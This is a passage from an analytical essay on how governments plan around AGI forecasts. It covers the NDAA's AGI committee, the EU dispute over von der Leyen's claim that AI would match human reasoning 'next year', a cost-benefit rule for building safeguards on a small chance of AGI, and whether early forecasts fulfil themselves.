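The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and ceases to exist on 31 December 2027, so it could disband before most forecasters expect AGI. But if the AI Futures Project is right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the committee would still exist when that happens.

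It is uncertain whether the committee will do much work. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA* that Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget and required only quarterly meetings, so it might meet just three or four times before its report is due. Its members are among the busiest people in the Pentagon and may delegate the work to subordinates with less authority. As of 30 June 2026, three months after the deadline for setting up the committee, no public information showed whether the Pentagon had done so. The law doesn't require an announcement, so the committee may have been meeting without one. Senator Jim Banks had asked for a briefing on it in March, and Basumallik and colleagues think such attention from even one or two members of Congress could keep the committee going.

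Another part of the same law suggests that Congress expects AI to change at a more ordinary pace. It gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to write a standard method for assessing its AI models, and until January 2028 to assess the main ones. If AI time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow more than sixtyfold between the law's passage and January 2028. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is in more of a hurry than Congress, and wrote in a January 2026 strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

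The government's vocabulary has since become less precise. President Trump directed federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and in October he created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate policy (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate. A future budget line for "super intelligence" could pay for an office chatbot or for systems far beyond human ability, so planners reading it won't be able to tell from the name whether officials expect AGI soon.

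### Planning around a rival's date

A government's plans may depend more on when it thinks a rival will have AGI than on when AGI will arrive. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discusses this in a set of papers for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania.

Karl Mueller argues that peace depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. Suppose a government fears that AGI would let its rival destroy its nuclear forces in a surprise attack. If it thinks the rival is two years from AGI, it will feel pressure to sabotage the project or start a war within those two years, even if the rival is actually 20 years away.

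James Fearon thinks this fear is mistaken. He argues that AGI would be unlikely to make a successful first strike possible, because a nuclear power can hide, move and disguise its weapons, and because nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions. If leaders accepted this, a forecast that a rival would reach AGI early would frighten them much less, but Mueller argues that they may not accept it.

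Mueller suggests three ways to prevent an attack. A country can protect its AI facilities so that an attack would fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer the rival something, such as shared technology, that makes peace more attractive. Retaliation is difficult when the attack is covert, because the victim may not know who sabotaged its data centre.

The contributors also disagree about whether it would be good for AGI to arrive early. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when no country knows how close the others are, so a fast and open race could be safer than a slow and secretive one. Miles Brundage expects AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and he thinks the speed is the danger, because rivals in a hurry neglect safety and security. Kreps' argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, which is rather unlikely because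 companies and armies that are competing hard have good reasons to hide their progress.

### Europe: "already next year"

In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, von der Leyen (2025) gave the most specific date from a leading politician. She said that when the European Union negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

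Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the date to argue for a more flexible budget. The EU had allocated 90% of its money in advance, based on plans from 2019 and 2020, and less than 4% was available for adapting to events. Two months after the speech, the Commission proposed a €2 trillion budget for 2028 to 2034, which von der Leyen called "more flexible" in *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*. She also gave floods, heatwaves, wars and trade disputes as reasons, so the proposal would probably have looked much the same without the sentence about human reasoning.

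The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for the evidence behind the date. About three months later, the Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge, the scientific literature and four people: Amodei, Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), an Italian account of the dispute, points out that three of the four lead companies that profit from high expectations of AI. The campaigners also found a link in the reply that pointed to ChatGPT, and complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had used a chatbot to write the reply.

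In November 2025 more than 70 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw her claim, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The group soon grew to over 200. Their letter, which a Czech blog reprinted in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), dismissed the statements of Amodei, Huang and Altman as marketing "driven by profit-motive and ideology rather than empirical evidence and formal proof".

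The critics are right that the date has a weak basis, but part of their case is unfair. The passage about the Commission's sources names only the three company leaders and leaves out Bengio, who does not run an AI company. The critics also ask for formal proof, which no forecast could provide, including one that AGI is far away.

A better objection is that von der Leyen presented a possibility as an expectation. Amodei had written that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could come "as early as 2026", as quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, which is the early end of a range. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said that human-level AI was probably three to five years away. She could have said that some experts thought it might happen as early as 2026 without weakening her argument for flexibility.

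The case for a flexible budget might even have been stronger without the forecast that AI would match human reasoning in 2026. If the Commission knew that date, it could plan for it. Flexibility is valuable because nobody knows, and von der Leyen herself said it was impossible to determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget. According to an unsigned online summary, *Ursula von der Leyen on Artificial Intelligence*, a Commission spokesperson similarly defended the remark as responsible planning rather than a firm prediction.

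The Commission's other plans do not seem to assume that AI will match human reasoning within a year. The EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years, or by 17% to 25% a year. Amodei estimates that the AI industry's new capacity roughly triples every year. If the Commission fully believed its president's date, it would presumably have tried to build much faster or explained why it didn't need to.

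Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, argue the opposite, that predictions of AGI have already shaped European policy and done serious harm. Both signed up to the campaign against von der Leyen's statement. They quote the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", and they warn about energy demand. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of the country's electricity in 2024. But they don't show that the EU would want fewer data centres if it expected AGI in 2060. Ordinary cloud services and today's AI models also need data centres.

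### When a small chance is enough

A government can prepare for AGI without deciding whether it will arrive in 2027 or 2050. Suppose at the start of 2027 it considers a safeguard, such as rebuilding the control systems of its power grid so that a very capable AI can't break into them. The work takes five years and costs *C*. If AGI arrives after the work is done, the safeguard prevents a loss of *L*. If the government doesn't start the work in 2027, it will start at the beginning of 2032.

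Starting now means that the safeguard is ready at the beginning of 2032 instead of 2037. The early start therefore pays off if AGI arrives from 2032 to 2036. If *p* is the chance of that, starting now is worthwhile when:

p × L > C

A high chance that AGI arrives in the next five years is a reason to look for a cruder safeguard that takes six months, not to start this one, which wouldn't be ready in time.

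The table applies the rule to the invented forecaster from the earlier example of medians and quartiles, to the median expert on the LEAP panel, and to an imaginary sceptic. The LEAP figure assumes that the expert's roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 is spread evenly over the years from 2027.

| Forecaster | Median date | Chance of AGI in 2032–2036 | Start now if the loss is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
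| Invented forecaster | 2036 | 20% | 5 times the cost |
| LEAP's median expert | Late 2050s | About 8% | 13 times the cost |
| Sceptic | After 2100 | 1% | 100 times the cost |

If the safeguard costs €2 billion and would avert a loss of €100 billion, the loss is 50 times the cost. The invented forecaster and the LEAP expert should both start now, although their median forecasts are more than 20 years apart, while the sceptic should wait. A government could therefore make this decision without resolving most of the disagreement about AGI.

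The rule is too strict in one respect, because it counts the safeguard's whole cost against five years of protection. If the government would have built the safeguard in 2032 anyway, starting now only means spending the money sooner.

In other respects the rule is too generous:

- The safeguard might not work. If it has only a 50% chance of working, the loss has to be twice as large to justify it.
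- Waiting has value. In five years the government will know more about what AGI looks like, and AI may be able to do the same work for a fraction of the price.
- Money is limited. Ten different safeguards might all pass the test when the government can afford only two, so it has to compare them with each other.
- Nobody knows *L*. If a planner puts the loss at the end of humanity, almost any probability is high enough, and the rule approves every safeguard that anyone proposes.

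Dividing a project into stages reduces the second problem. If the design takes a year and costs a tenth of the total, the government can pay for the design to keep the 2032 date achievable, then look at the evidence again before it spends the rest. A safeguard is easier still to justify if it is useful without AGI, such as protecting a power grid from AI hackers in ways that also protect it from human ones.

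A government can justify building a safeguard against a small chance of AGI because it loses €2 billion if the safeguard proves unnecessary. An AI company can't use the same reasoning to order compute, because ordering $1 trillion of it on a 10% chance of AGI would probably bankrupt the company.

### Do early forecasts make themselves come true?

A forecast that AGI will arrive soon can attract investment, which can pay for chips and researchers that could bring AGI sooner. Leaders of AI companies who need investors have a reason to make such forecasts.

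Parts of the mechanism are real. Amodei's account shows that expected revenue determines how much compute a company orders, and that a company that orders too much has more left for research. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, AI progress depends on the growth of compute, so the extra research would bring milestones forward. The commission's call for an AGI programme suggests that governments could react as well. If Congress had funded the programme, belief in a race would have added public money to the private spending.

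There is less evidence that forecasts strongly affect investment. Over the year to early 2026, the Metaculus median date for AGI slipped by about two years, while the largest technology companies planned a steep increase in capital expenditure. Researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence was more than a decade earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey, but estimates of OpenAI's compute show no clear change in its growth. These comparisons don't rule out a link, because investors may listen to company leaders more than to Metaculus or surveys of researchers.

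Amodei's own behaviour is better evidence of how companies use AGI forecasts, because he expects AGI early and controls a large budget. He still ordered far less compute than his forecast for the technology would suggest, because he was unsure about revenue. He also pointed out that Anthropic couldn't have bought $10 trillion of compute for 2027, because the world couldn't produce that much.

Suppose some news moves everyone's expected date for AGI a year earlier, and developers respond by buying more compute. The extra compute brings AGI forward a little more, which moves expectations again, and so on. Each round is smaller than the last unless developers react very strongly. The possible size of this effect can be estimated with the rule that tripling its compute puts a developer a year ahead.

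| Increase in compute when the expected date moves a year earlier | AGI brought forward in the first round | Total shift, including the original year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 month | 13 months |
| 50% | 4 months | 19 months |
| 100% | 8 months | 33 months |
| 200% | 12 months | No limit in theory |

When the expected date of AGI moves earlier, developers may add compute, which brings AGI sooner and moves the expected date earlier again. This loop would continue without dying out only if developers tripled their compute each time the date moved a year earlier, and a shortage of chips would stop them long before that. If they added a more plausible 10%, the loop would bring AGI about a month sooner. If the news that moved the date was hype, AGI would still arrive about a month sooner, but only because of the added compute.

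Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon can also slow development. Amodei called for pacing AI development because he expected dangerous capabilities within six to 12 months. Someone who expected them in 30 years would have had little reason to do so. The same forecast can persuade an investor to pay for another data centre and a safety researcher to demand a pause.

An overoptimistic forecast could also delay AGI. If companies order compute in expectation of revenue that arrives three years late, some of them will fail. Buyers may get their data centres cheaply, but investors who have just lost hundreds of billions of dollars will be slow to fund the next, larger ones. Research could then speed up for a year or two before slowing down for several years.
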